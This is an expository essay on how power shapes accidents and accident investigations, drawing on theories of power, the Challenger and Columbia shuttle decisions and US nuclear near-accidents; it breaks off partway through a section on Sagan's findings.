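# Power in safety research: accident investigation, risk governance and the lessons for AI safety

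## What power means and how safety research explains accidents

Safety science is the academic study of how accidents happen and how organisations prevent them. Its engineers, psychologists and sociologists work mostly on settings such as aircraft, chemical works, nuclear plants and hospitals. Most of them now accept that the organisation contributes to a serious accident, as well as whoever was at the controls. They disagree about how far power explains why an accident happened and why the official account of it reads as it does. Power here means the ability of some people to command, silence or overrule others, or to settle what counts as a fact.

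The disagreement shows in how writers treat the common remark after an accident that nobody spoke up. Some treat it as an explanation. Feldman, in a 2004 analysis of NASA's Space Shuttle accidents, traced the misjudged risks to overconfidence in numbers and lost organisational memory, then concluded that engineers must speak up or lose their licences. Dekker and Nyce (2013) argue in *There is safety in power, or power in safety* that such advice does not explain why people stay silent. A junior surgeon who has been trained to question seniors still has a reason to stay silent, because she needs letters of recommendation from them.

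This kind of silence is common. Frances Milliken of New York University and two colleagues found that most of 40 employees at knowledge companies had concerns, such as about workflow or ethics, that they had not raised with a supervisor. One common reason, according to NYU Stern's notice of the work, *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence* (2015), was the belief that raising them would make no difference. That belief may be mistaken, or it may reflect a correct understanding of who makes the decisions, and telling which requires some idea of what power is.

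### Four views of power

In a hypothetical accident, a technician works nights at a paper mill, on a machine with a bearing that has begun to grind. The machine should be stopped, but it keeps running, and some days later the bearing seizes and a roller breaks loose.

In the simplest version of the story she asks her supervisor to stop the machine and he refuses. The political scientist Robert Dahl had this kind of case in view in 1957. For Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not have done anyway. A man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right, and watches them do so, has no power over them. A policeman who turns traffic left when it would have gone straight on does. Dahl put the difference into probabilities. Let p₁ be the probability that B responds in a certain way when A acts, and p₂ the probability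 that B responds in that way when A does not act. The amount of A's power over B, for that act and that response, is

M = p₁ − p₂

In Dahl's example, a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. The chance rises to 99 in 100 if his professor threatens to fail him, so M, the difference between the two probabilities, is 0.98. Suppose the technician at the mill would run the grinding machine on one night in ten by her own judgement, and on nine nights in ten when the supervisor tells her to. The supervisor's power over her in this matter is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8.

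The number means little on its own, so Dahl wanted any statement of power to include its base (here the supervisor's say over shifts and contracts), the means by which he uses that base (an order, a threat) and its scope (the machine, and presumably not how she votes). Dahl also insisted on establishing the order of events. If the head of sales first proposed every policy that a company president announces, the president is not the one running the company. An investigator who wants to know who kept a machine running likewise needs a record of who said what and when.

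Safety researchers often call this view "power as possession", because it treats power as something a person or group has and uses to get others to act against their wishes or judgement. The label is a little unfair to Dahl, who described power as a relation among people, but it fits his method of looking for power, which was to find open disputes and see who won them. Steven Lukes, in *Power: A Radical View* (second edition, 2005), describes how Dahl did this in New Haven, Connecticut. For each decision he studied on redevelopment, schools and political nominations, Dahl noted who had proposed the winning option, who had vetoed other options and who had lost, then tallied the successes and defeats. At the mill, the same method would pick up every refused request, but it would find nothing where no one had made a request.

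Now suppose she never asks. The weekly maintenance meeting covers output, absences and overdue orders. A stoppage gets onto the agenda only if the production manager sponsors it, and his bonus depends on tonnage. She keeps the matter to herself, and the minutes record no conflict. This is agenda power, the ability to keep a question from being raised or decided. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) calls the process nondecision-making. Prevailing values, rules and institutions limit decisions to "safe" issues, which benefits people who may not even know it is happening. The paper takes a real case from a study of Springdale, a small town whose school administrators had grievances but kept quiet after considering the town's rural values, its tradition of deciding everything by unanimous vote and the shortage of professionals among its leaders.

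Bachrach and Baratz granted that nobody can observe a decision that never took place, but replied that the grievance can be found, along with the rules and habits that keep it down. That seems right for the mill, where an investigator could interview the technician and read the rules of the meeting. They also held that B submits to power only when B complies out of fear of a penalty. A trained soldier who halts at an armed sentry's order because he believes in obeying sentries is responding to authority instead. Likewise, the technician submits to power if she runs the machine because she fears for her contract, but not if she does so because she thinks the supervisor knows more about bearings, and the machine's log would look the same in both cases. Following the political scientist Carl Friedrich, they warned that a long run of successes can mislead. A safety department whose every recommendation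 management accepts may be strong, or it may have learned to recommend only what management will accept.

In another version, she never thinks of stopping. Bearings have been grinding at this mill for as long as she has worked there, managers praise crews for unbroken runs, and she is proud of hers. Lukes argued that power can be at work here too, by shaping what people perceive and want so that they accept their place and have no grievance to suppress. He thought Dahl, Bachrach and Baratz had all missed this dimension of power.

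It is also the hardest to prove. The political scientist Nelson Polsby, one of Dahl's allies, complained that an analyst who assigns "real" interests to people can dismiss whatever they say to the contrary as false consciousness, so no evidence could count against the theory. James Scott, who studied peasants and slaves, held that people under domination are nearly always resisting, openly or covertly. Jon Elster argued that power cannot produce willing compliance at all. Lukes replied with cases such as John Stuart Mill's account of Victorian women who had come to see their subjection as natural. But he later called it a mistake to have equated power with A affecting B against B's interests, because power is a capacity that its holder may never need to use, and because people can also be powerful by serving the interests of others.

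Polsby's objection has less force at the mill than in politics, since nobody doubts that the technician has an interest in the roller staying where it is. It is still hard to show that anyone's power kept her from heeding the noise, because habit could have had the same effect. The case for power would be much stronger if crews at a similar mill, where unbroken runs earned no praise, stopped their machines at the same sound.

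Finally, suppose she does notice, and fills in a fault report. The form has boxes for temperature, vibration reading and part number but none for a noise, and the software sends back any report without a reading. An engineer designed the form years ago to get clean data, and no manager meant to silence her. After the accident, an investigator searches the database and finds no record of a fault.

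The French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault wrote about this sort of power, which works through routine and knowledge. Procedures, categories and accepted facts shape what people do without anyone needing to command. In passages collected in Hendricks's teaching handout *Michel Foucault* (2014), he denied that anyone can own power as people own wealth. Power passes through people, including the supervisor, and it operates when one action structures the "possible field of action of others". He tied power closely to knowledge, and thought every society has a "régime of truth": kinds of statement that it accepts as true, techniques for arriving at them, and people with the standing to say what is true. At the mill, a vibration reading counts as evidence under that régime, but what a technician hears does not. In a similar real case, described in the sociologist Charles Perrow's encyclopedia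 entry *Accidents, Normal*, petrochemical plants gave some of their riskiest maintenance to contractors, whose deaths did not count in the industry's safety statistics.

Foucault said that people can always change the situation they are in. He kept the word "domination" for relations so fixed that one side can no longer reverse them. Readers have often taken him to mean that nobody escapes domination, but Lukes thinks this reading comes more from Foucault's rhetoric than from the substance of his work. The technician also has some freedom. She could enter a reading high enough to get attention, much as nurses, in Dekker and Nyce's account, choose the wording and urgency of a report to get a doctor to act.

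Despite their disagreements, Dahl, Bachrach and Baratz, Lukes and Foucault are all concerned with power over others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* observes. They pay much less attention to a group's ability to act together, as when a night crew agrees to stop the line.

### How safety researchers explain accidents

Safety researchers developed most of their explanations of accidents without this theory in mind. Dekker (2019), in *The Science of Safety*, reviews these explanations decade by decade and finds that most began as attempts to explain the system but ended up focusing on the people who work in it.

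The oldest and most familiar explanation of accidents is human error, meaning that a person did the wrong thing or failed to do the right one. The psychologist James Reason distinguished slips, where someone carries out a good plan badly, from mistakes, where the plan itself is wrong. He also added the hidden weaknesses that designers and managers leave in a system long before an operator encounters them. Rank can contribute to error through the authority gradient, the difference in rank within a team that makes juniors slow to challenge seniors. It may also affect whether somebody decides to call an act an error. Perrow argued in 1984 that formal investigations tend to start from operator error and stop there, because a faulty design would mean expensive refits and a finding against management would threaten the people in charge. Dekker and Nyce suspect that the reason is less deliberate.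 A causal link is easier to demonstrate when an action is closer to the accident in space and time, so investigators who follow accepted methods will settle on operator error even if nobody is protecting anyone.

Normal accident theory is Perrow's claim that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators foresee. In a tightly coupled system, processes run fast and in a fixed order, with little slack, so one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can take an absent teacher's class, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow built the theory on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania,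 where four failures coincided, though the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. In the pure case nobody has done anything seriously wrong, so rank and interest play little part in the accident itself. They matter earlier, when what Perrow calls elites decide to build such systems and production pressure multiplies the small failures that can combine. They also affect who may act in an emergency. Tight coupling requires central control, but complexity requires letting people on the spot use their own judgment, and Perrow found that designers and managers usually prefer central control.

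High reliability researchers, by contrast, study organisations that run hazardous technology and have very few accidents. To explain this record, they stress training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level. Scholars have long disagreed about whether these findings refute Perrow. Much of the resulting advice is to leave the judgement of risk to the people closest to the operation. This is a proposal about rank, though the researchers seldom present it as one, because somebody senior has to allow it and can presumably reverse it.

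Safety culture refers to the shared beliefs and habits about risk in an organisation, which researchers and consultants often measure with staff surveys. Calling these beliefs "shared" can hide the different interests of groups within the organisation. Dekker and Nyce cite a study of hospitals by Thaden and colleagues (2006) in which physicians gave the most favourable ratings of how fairly their hospital treated staff after errors, nurses gave the least favourable, and non-clinical staff came in between. An average across the three groups would hide these differences. The sociologist Susan Silbey went further in 2009, arguing that talk of culture tends to put responsibility on low-level workers and obscure the conflicting interests above them.

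System safety is an engineering approach, associated with Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that treats safety as a problem of controlling a whole system, including its managers and regulators. Each level sets limits on the one below and relies on reports from it. An accident means that some limit was missing, wrong or unenforced, and the analyst works upward from the machine to find out why. Power fits most obviously into this approach, of all those covered here, because its diagrams include directors and regulators as well as equipment. But an analyst can draw an arrow to show that a regulator controls a company without asking whether the regulator has the staff to check anything, or whether the company helped to write the rule.

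Stian Antonsen complained in 2009 that safety researchers rarely address power, and Dekker and Nyce made the same complaint four years later. *Revisiting the issue of power in safety research* (Antonsen and Almklov, 2019) reviewed what studies of power had contributed.

### Investigations, trials and software that decides

An accident investigation produces a report, which normally sets out what happened and in what order, the causes, and recommendations to whoever could prevent a repetition. A trial has the narrower task of deciding whether a particular person or company broke the law or owes damages, and the court need not consider whether the accident could happen again. Civil aviation makes this separation explicit. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international flight, makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and excludes apportioning blame or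 liability. Investigators can therefore name a cause that involves no offence, such as a form without a box for noise, but their recommendations are usually not binding.

A court can also decide a case on an incomplete record. Dekker and Nyce mention a nurse who was convicted of manslaughter after a fatal medication error. A doctor had written an ambiguous, unsigned order for the drug. The order disappeared a few days after the death, so the defence could never use it.

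Causes are the part of an accident report most open to dispute, because investigators have to choose how far back to trace them. At the mill, the bearing failed, the technician filed no valid report, the form had no place for what she knew, and the company may have cut its maintenance budget. These can all be true, but the remedy depends on which one the investigators call the cause. It could be a training course, a new form or a larger budget, and each would burden different people.

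Hindsight makes the choice harder. Perrow notes that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident tend to blame A and B, although nobody has looked at the plants that had both and ran safely. He also describes a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia that government inspectors declared very safe shortly before a gas release in the 1980s. After the release, the inspectors returned, called the plant an accident waiting to happen and fined the company. Hindsight can affect even an independent investigation, although some kinds of pressure are less of a problem when the investigating body does not answer to those it investigates and can compel evidence from them.

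Some decisions cause harm without any machine breaking. An algorithmic decision system is software that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people, together with the organisation that runs it. Suppose the mill buys a program that scores technicians on unplanned stoppages and gives the best shifts to those with the fewest. A technician who stops a grinding machine now loses income, even though no supervisor has refused her anything. Under this definition, the system includes the managers who chose that score and could change it, so an investigator who examined only the code would miss them.

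## The Challenger launch decision: culture or power

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger in the cold weather forecast for the next morning. Their managers reversed the advice within a few hours. Challenger took off the next day and broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people aboard. Researchers broadly agree on this sequence but disagree about whether the managers used their rank to overrule the engineers, or whether managers and engineers had together spent years learning to treat a dangerous fault as normal.

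### From the first damaged seals to the launch

Thiokol built each booster in segments, with two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealing each joint. At ignition, pressure inside the rocket bends the joint and opens a gap, and the first ring has a fraction of a second to move into it. Cold rubber is harder and moves more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's engineers, compared using a cold ring to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. He was confident that the seal would form in the first 170 milliseconds, but much less confident after that.

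Most of the evidence about the decision comes from testimony to the 1986 Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers. Since December 1982, NASA had classed the O-rings as "Criticality 1", meaning that they had no backup and their failure could destroy the shuttle. Several shuttles had come back with damaged seals. After one flight in 1985 showed erosion of a second ring, which meant that the first had failed, NASA placed a launch constraint on the flights that followed. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, waived the constraint six times in a row. Jesse Moore, who was in charge of all shuttle flights, and Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager under him, did not know about the constraint or the waivers when they reviewed Challenger's readiness. The papers for that review were several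 inches thick but did not mention the O-ring problem.

The coldest launch so far had been in January 1985, when the rings were at 53°F (about 12°C) by Thiokol's calculation. Afterwards, engineers found that hot gas had got past the first of the two rings and turned a long arc of the grease between them as black as coal. On 27 January 1986 the forecast for the next morning was in the twenties Fahrenheit, well below freezing. Thiokol's engineers in Utah met that afternoon and were adamant that this was too cold to launch. Allan McDonald, the company's representative at the launch site in Florida, asked them to prepare a recommendation and to make sure it was an engineering decision and not a management one.

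At 8:45 that evening, the engineers began presenting their charts by telephone to NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Someone on the line objected that a flight at 75°F had also let gas past a seal. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had let through much more. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't and that he had been trying since October to get data on how the rubber behaved. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then gave the company's conclusion that NASA should not launch below 53°F.

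Mulloy did not accept the reasoning. He later testified that he may have asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. His objection was that the company was in effect proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled at the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Joseph Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol and had so far backed his engineers, asked for five minutes off the line.

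The five minutes became thirty. About ten engineers and four managers were in the room in Utah. By Boisjoly's account, he and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. Each stopped when he saw that he was not persuading them. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, said that they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers agreed to recommend launching. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read the new recommendation over the telephone from a notepad. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning. The temperature was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster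 Became a Case Study*.

### Flawed process, shared habit or plain authority

The Commission called the decision flawed and blamed the process that led to it. It found that senior managers received incomplete and sometimes misleading information, and that NASA's management structure let safety problems bypass the people who had to approve the launch. The Commission considered it "highly unlikely" that those people would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts. It also found that Marshall had put pressure on Thiokol, its contractor. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the Commission had singled out Marshall and Mulloy for especially harsh criticism and had described "unrelenting pressure" for more shuttle flights.

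The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first believed, as many people did, that managers under schedule pressure had broken NASA's rules and knowingly risked seven lives. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls that she was looking for a case of misconduct by an organisation other than a business, and that Challenger seemed ideal. She picked the three most controversial apparent rule violations to study closely. In the thirteenth month of the project, she discovered that all three had complied with NASA's rules. She discarded her hypothesis and set out to reconstruct every decision about the boosters from 1977 onwards. Her sources included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and her own interviews. Nearly 60 per cent of the people the investigators interviewed never testified in public.

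The result was a long book in 1996 and the idea Vaughan is best known for, the normalisation of deviance, in which a work group gradually comes to accept warning signs as normal. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) explains how this happened with the O-rings. The shuttle was a new design that NASA meant to reuse, so everyone expected it to come back with some damage. Most flights had no booster problem. When one did, the engineers first treated the damage as an increased risk, then found a local cause, fixed it, and used tests and calculations to show that the seal could tolerate that much damage. The next flight often had no damage, which seemed to confirm their analysis. When new damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. The engineers and managers were not hiding anything, and each step looked like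 sound engineering at the time.

Two further conditions kept the belief going. The first was what Vaughan calls the culture of production. Congress had approved the shuttle on the promise that it would largely pay for itself by flying often. NASA's staff therefore had to keep to a schedule and a budget, and follow a growing number of procedures, while still meeting the exacting technical standards of the Apollo moon programme. It was very hard to justify stopping flights for long tests of a fault that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Following every procedure also reassured people that they had done enough. The second was structural secrecy, meaning that an organisation's structure can keep knowledge from people even when nobody is concealing it. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and senior reviewers could question only what the work groups showed them.

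Charles Perrow rejected the emphasis on culture in his afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*. He argued that managers had used their authority over engineers and that talk of culture hid this. He also did not regard Challenger as a normal accident, one that complexity and tight coupling make inevitable, although Vaughan's book had classed it as one. Allinson (1998) points out this irony in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a furious review of Vaughan's book.

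Allinson's main complaint is that Vaughan leaves nobody responsible. She argued that the people at the teleconference were unlikely to have decided otherwise, given the cultures to which they belonged. Allinson replied that this would make them cogs in a machine, and that by the same reasoning nobody should have been condemned at Nuremberg. He thought "mistake" too mild a word for a decision to risk seven lives against the advice of the engineers who knew the part best. He also listed choices that people had made long before that night, such as selecting Thiokol's booster design, which had ranked last of four on its engineering. He was not impressed that NASA's managers had followed the rules. Senior officials had testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had been told of the engineers' resistance, so he thought someone should have told them even if the rules did not require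 it.

Allinson is right that obeying a rule does not settle whether a person acted well, but he makes Vaughan more of a determinist than she is. In her 1998 article, Vaughan says that punishment is appropriate and that people must answer for the harm they cause. She objects that punishing them leaves in place the conditions that will shape the choices of whoever gets the job next. She can consistently hold both views, although "unlikely to have been otherwise" is an odd description of a recommendation that was different until the last half hour.

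Vaughan also gives power a role in the disaster. In the same article she writes that "powerful elites" in Congress, the administration and the top of NASA set up the tragedy by making political bargains that brought production pressure into engineering work and put civilians on the shuttle to promote the agency. She describes Mulloy and his colleagues challenging Thiokol so harshly that they intimidated its engineers and managers, and she says that some people kept quiet out of deference to authority. In *System Effects*, she faults the Rogers Commission for failing to mention "the consequent power that managers wielded over engineers", which stifled the engineers' contribution to crucial decisions, a criticism Perrow could have made. *Taming Prometheus* (Silbey, 2009), a review that finds almost nothing about power in the literature promoting safety culture, credits Vaughan with writing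 at length about how little credibility people low in a hierarchy have with those above them.

Vaughan and Perrow both think that rank and money mattered, so their dispute is narrower than it first appears. Vaughan thinks rank and money mostly shaped what everyone, including the managers, saw as reasonable, while Perrow thinks the managers had the authority to get their way and used it. The testimony about that evening offers some evidence of which account fits better.

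### Dissent, proof and the last word

The engineers did speak up. Boisjoly and Thompson argued until they gave up, and McDonald argued with Mulloy in Florida during the caucus. McDonald told the NASA managers that if anything went wrong, he would not want to be the person explaining to a board of inquiry why he had approved the flight. Better training in speaking up would probably not have saved Challenger, because it is hard to see what more these men should have said.

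Only the people in Utah heard this argument, though, because the line to Alabama and Florida was on mute. When Reinartz asked for objections, the engineers in Utah said nothing. Hardy took their silence at face value and told the Commission that nobody had been restrained from expressing a view. Early the next morning, Reinartz told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the weather but that the discussion had ended in agreement. Lucas understood that Thiokol and Marshall were unanimous. He testified that he would have objected had he known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight.

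Boisjoly told the Commission that he stayed silent because he had had his say and would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide. Bachrach and Baratz would call this authority and not power, since Boisjoly did not mention fearing for his job. He thought the managers were wrong but that the decision was theirs. That belief was cultural in Vaughan's sense, since engineers learn it in their training and at work, but it led him to accept a superior's power to overrule him. Culture and power are not competing explanations on this point, because the culture consisted largely of beliefs about who had power.

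The burden of proof is harder to assign to culture or power. In a normal readiness review, a contractor has to show that its equipment is safe to fly. Boisjoly said that on this night the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that it was not, and Lund agreed. Rogers asked Lund why he had changed his mind when he changed his hat. Lund answered that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, and that he realised only days later that the roles had switched. He said they had spent the evening trying to prove that the motor would not work, and could not.

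Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that no one could have proved that the seals would all fail, because five of them held. Allinson argues more generally that nobody can show that a flight is certain to fail, so whoever wants to put lives at risk must show that it is safe enough. Vaughan's book had instead argued that the burden of proof shifted because Thiokol had departed from its usual position of recommending launch. This may well be right as an account of how people in the meeting came to think as they did. Mulloy certainly thought that way, since he took the existing launch rules as the starting point and saw the 53°F limit as new. But Allinson is right that this does not justify the shift.

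The standard of proof was also uneven. NASA asked Boisjoly for numbers and gave little weight to what he had seen on returned boosters. Mulloy relied partly on two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked whether the tests had used an actual joint; they had used a scaled test device. Both sides were extrapolating, but NASA faulted only Boisjoly's side for it. This fits well with Foucault's idea that power works through routine and knowledge. A group that trusts measurements will discount a warning based on photographs, without anyone deciding to silence the person who took them.

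The engineers could have met NASA's standard with data that was already available. According to Vaughan, two investigators for the Commission, neither of them an engineer, later plotted temperature against seal damage for every launch, including those without damage, and the link with cold was conclusive. Thiokol's engineers had rushed to finish their charts by a deadline they had set themselves, so that NASA could decide before expensive launch preparations began at midnight. Some of the charts contained errors that undercut their argument. Vaughan also reports that all but one of the engineers left the teleconference expecting more damage to the seals but no catastrophe. These facts count against the view that the managers knew the truth and suppressed it. Mason testified that he was reassured by a test in which O-rings still sealed after Thiokol had cut large pieces out of them, and he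 may have been entirely sincere. His decision was still an exercise of power, because people with authority usually believe they are right when they use it.

Perrow's case is strongest on who could reverse the advice against launching. In Utah, four managers made the final decision, and nobody polled the engineers or asked them to help write the rationale that Kilminster read out. Boisjoly said that no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching, before or after the caucus. (Allinson overstates this when he says that nearly twenty engineers voted against the flight, since the engineers did not vote.) If shared habits of judgement were the whole explanation, engineers and managers who had worked on the same boosters for years should have read the evidence the same way. They had mostly done so before, and Boisjoly's chart set out the grounds on which they had kept flying. That night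 they split by rank. Lund, who was both an engineer and a manager, changed his opinion after his superior asked him to think as a manager.

It is less clear how much power NASA had over Thiokol. Thiokol had a veto in principle, since Hardy had said he would not launch without its agreement. Dahl's measure depends on what Thiokol would have done if Marshall had accepted its advice. Thiokol would almost certainly have kept to that advice, which Lund and Kilminster had both endorsed, and this suggests that Marshall had considerable power over the company. But the measure would give the same result if Marshall had persuaded Thiokol with a good argument. Lund said Marshall's reaction made him wonder what he had missed, while Mason said the harsh remarks made little difference to him. Mulloy insisted that Thiokol itself had asked for the caucus. He and Hardy both recalled that just before the caucus,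 McDonald had asked Kilminster to consider that the second ring might seal if the first did not, which Hardy took as a point in favour of launching. No witness described a threat. Thiokol may have changed its advice without one because its customer was appalled, but the testimony cannot show how much that mattered.

Managers also used power that night by deciding who would hear about the dispute. During the first telephone call, in the early evening, a Marshall manager recommended telling Aldrich, the programme manager. Reinartz confirmed to the Commission that he decided not to. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy told Aldrich by telephone that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters, but did not mention the two-hour argument about whether the boosters would work. When a Commission member asked why, he said that it had been an issue for his own level of management and that they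 had resolved it. Vaughan maintains that the rules allowed this, and she may be right. If so, the rules gave two middle managers the power to keep the question from everyone above them, which is a form of agenda power. Her finding that nobody broke the rules rebuts the accusation of misconduct but not Perrow's charge, because people in organisations mostly exercise power within the rules. According to Allinson, nobody told the astronauts about the O-ring problem or asked for their consent either.

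Vaughan's account is the better one for the years before 1986, with some reservations. The Commission's history of the joint records that NASA rejected its own engineers' judgement that the design was unacceptable, and then played down the problem in management briefings. Some Thiokol engineers working on the seals in 1985 were openly frustrated. So the belief that the risk was acceptable was never universal, and rank probably helped decide whose doubts counted. Still, none of the 24 flights before Challenger required anyone to overrule a Thiokol recommendation against flying, so authority settled the matter only after habit had stopped producing agreement.

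### Columbia

In 2003 a piece of foam insulation came off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and struck its left wing. The shuttle broke up during re-entry, killing its crew of seven. Foam had been hitting shuttles for years. A few days after the accident, the programme manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a similar piece at a press conference and said, "We were comfortable with it." The Columbia Accident Investigation Board hired Vaughan as a researcher and writer, and its report adopted much of her analysis. According to Vaughan, NASA had again normalised a known fault, amid a culture of production and structural secrecy, because the organisational causes of the Challenger accident remained.

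The loss of Columbia in 2003 is strong evidence against any explanation of the Challenger launch decision that rests on the character of a few managers. After 1986, NASA had transferred the people responsible for it or let them retire early, and had brought astronauts into management. Yet different people made the same kind of error, this time about foam insulation instead of O-rings. The accident is weaker evidence that Vaughan was right and Perrow wrong. Vaughan helped write the Columbia report, so its agreement with her was not independent. The hierarchy and the budget pressure had lasted as long as the culture, so a second accident was to be expected on either view. The Columbia investigation also could not determine whether Mason and Mulloy should have acted differently in 1986, the question that matters most to Allinson.

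The board's findings on NASA's safety staff do support those who stress power. The Rogers Commission had recommended a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety work across the agency. NASA set up the office but did not give it that authority. The safety staff at each space centre reported to the centre's director, and the programmes they were supposed to check still funded them.

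## Near-accidents with US nuclear weapons and the limits of organisational learning

NASA lost Columbia to an error similar to the one that destroyed Challenger, even though a presidential commission had investigated the earlier accident. The organisations that run US nuclear weapons have had to learn from smaller events, since none of their weapons has ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, asked whether this record came from good organisation or luck, and searched military archives for near-accidents. Nuclear weapons were a hard test for the view that serious accidents are inevitable, because few organisations have had stronger reasons to avoid them, or more money and discipline to do so.

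### A false alarm during the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Its missile-warning radars all faced north, towards the Soviet Union, so the Air Force hurriedly turned three other radars towards the island in an operation called Falling Leaves. The most capable was at Moorestown, New Jersey. The two backups, at Laredo in Texas and Thomasville in Alabama, lacked spare parts and maintenance instructions, and Thomasville was out of service for more than 16 per cent of the emergency.

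Just before 9 a.m. on 28 October, the Moorestown operators told the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) that a nuclear attack was under way and that a missile would land 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. The physician and anti-nuclear campaigner Alan Phillips, drawing largely on Sagan, writes in *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War* that someone at Moorestown was running a test tape simulating a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. The radar crew normally received notice of passing satellites, but the facility that supplied it was busy with other work during the crisis. When the operators rechecked their data, the result again indicated an attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. No backup radar was working that could have contradicted them. NORAD went on alert, but there was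 no explosion near Tampa at 9:02.

At 5:26 that afternoon the Laredo radar, which had only just come into service, produced another false alarm when its operators mistook a satellite for two missiles over Georgia. NORAD's staff thought the warning came from Moorestown, which they trusted more than Laredo, and the staff at Moorestown did not correct them.

Both alarms reached NORAD immediately by telephone, but the later official reports recorded no serious false warnings. The after-action report even recommended setting up the same radars in any future crisis. Sagan found at least three false warnings by reading the log books and unit histories and interviewing people who were there. *Operation Falling Leaves* (Kelly, 2012) reproduces his account at length. The earliest came on 26 October, when the Air Force test-fired a Titan II missile from Florida and nobody had thought to warn Moorestown.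 The crew took a few tense minutes to see that the missile was heading away from the United States. In this case the Air Force learned quickly. A colonel flew to Florida to arrange advance notice of launches, and apparently no later US test caused an alarm.

The officer behind the official account could honestly have decided that an alarm which ended within minutes was not serious. But anyone who relied on that account would not have learned that a test tape could look like the start of a war. On 9 November 1979, an exercise tape running on a live computer system made screens at four command centres show a full-scale Soviet attack. Aircraft took off, including the president's emergency command post, without the president on board. Phillips writes that the authorities built a separate site for running such tapes only after this alarm. The computers and staff had changed since 1962, so a fuller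 report might not have prevented the 1979 alarm, but it would have given later designers a good reason to keep test tapes off live systems.

### The bomber near Thule

From 1961 the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. One of them flew near the missile-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, and also served as a backup means of communication.

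The bomber near Thule proved useful on 24 November 1961, when every line between NORAD and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, went dead. Strategic Air Command also lost contact with its three warning stations. Either the Soviet Union had attacked or several supposedly independent lines had failed together. Bomber crews across the United States started their engines. The bomber near Thule then contacted the warning stations by radio and reported that there had been no attack. The lines had all run through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

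On 21 January 1968 a US bomber carrying four nuclear bombs caught fire near Thule air base. The navigator's rubber cushions had blocked a heating vent, according to PS Audio's magazine article *Command and Control*. The crew had no time to contact headquarters before bailing out, and the empty aircraft flew over the base and crashed on the ice seven miles beyond it. The conventional explosives in the bombs detonated and scattered plutonium around the wreck (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016).

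There was no nuclear explosion, but Phillips writes that nobody could guarantee at the time that the conventional explosives would not trigger one. If they had, headquarters would have had three ways of finding out what had happened: direct radio, an automatic alarm that detected nuclear flashes, and the radio link through the bomber, the backup that had ruled out an attack in 1961. The alarm would have shown red and both radio links would have gone dead, just as they would in a Soviet attack on the station, so in 1968 the backup could have contributed to a false warning.

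Officials in Washington were poorly placed to spot this danger. The map of bomber routes that the president had approved showed no flight near Thule, and Phillips concludes that the route had apparently changed without anyone telling the White House. If so, the president could not object to the flight because he did not know about it, which is a plain form of agenda power even if nobody meant to keep the change from him.

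*Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* reports that the United States ended its airborne alert the day after the Thule crash. This was a more thorough remedy than another safety device, because it removed the risk of a bomber on airborne alert crashing into a warning station. But it came late, after several accidents involving nuclear-armed bombers, and the Union of Concerned Scientists calls Thule the "final straw". Sagan found that some crashes of B-52s carrying thermonuclear weapons had vanished from the official histories, so not all of those accidents had entered the institutional memory.

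### Which theory the archives supported

Sagan treated high reliability research and normal accident theory as rival predictions about what he would find. According to the online essay *High reliability organizations*, he took the reliability researchers to expect serious accidents to be rare where leaders put safety first, independent backups cover for one another, people close to a problem have the authority to act, staff train constantly, and the organisation learns from its accidents and near misses.

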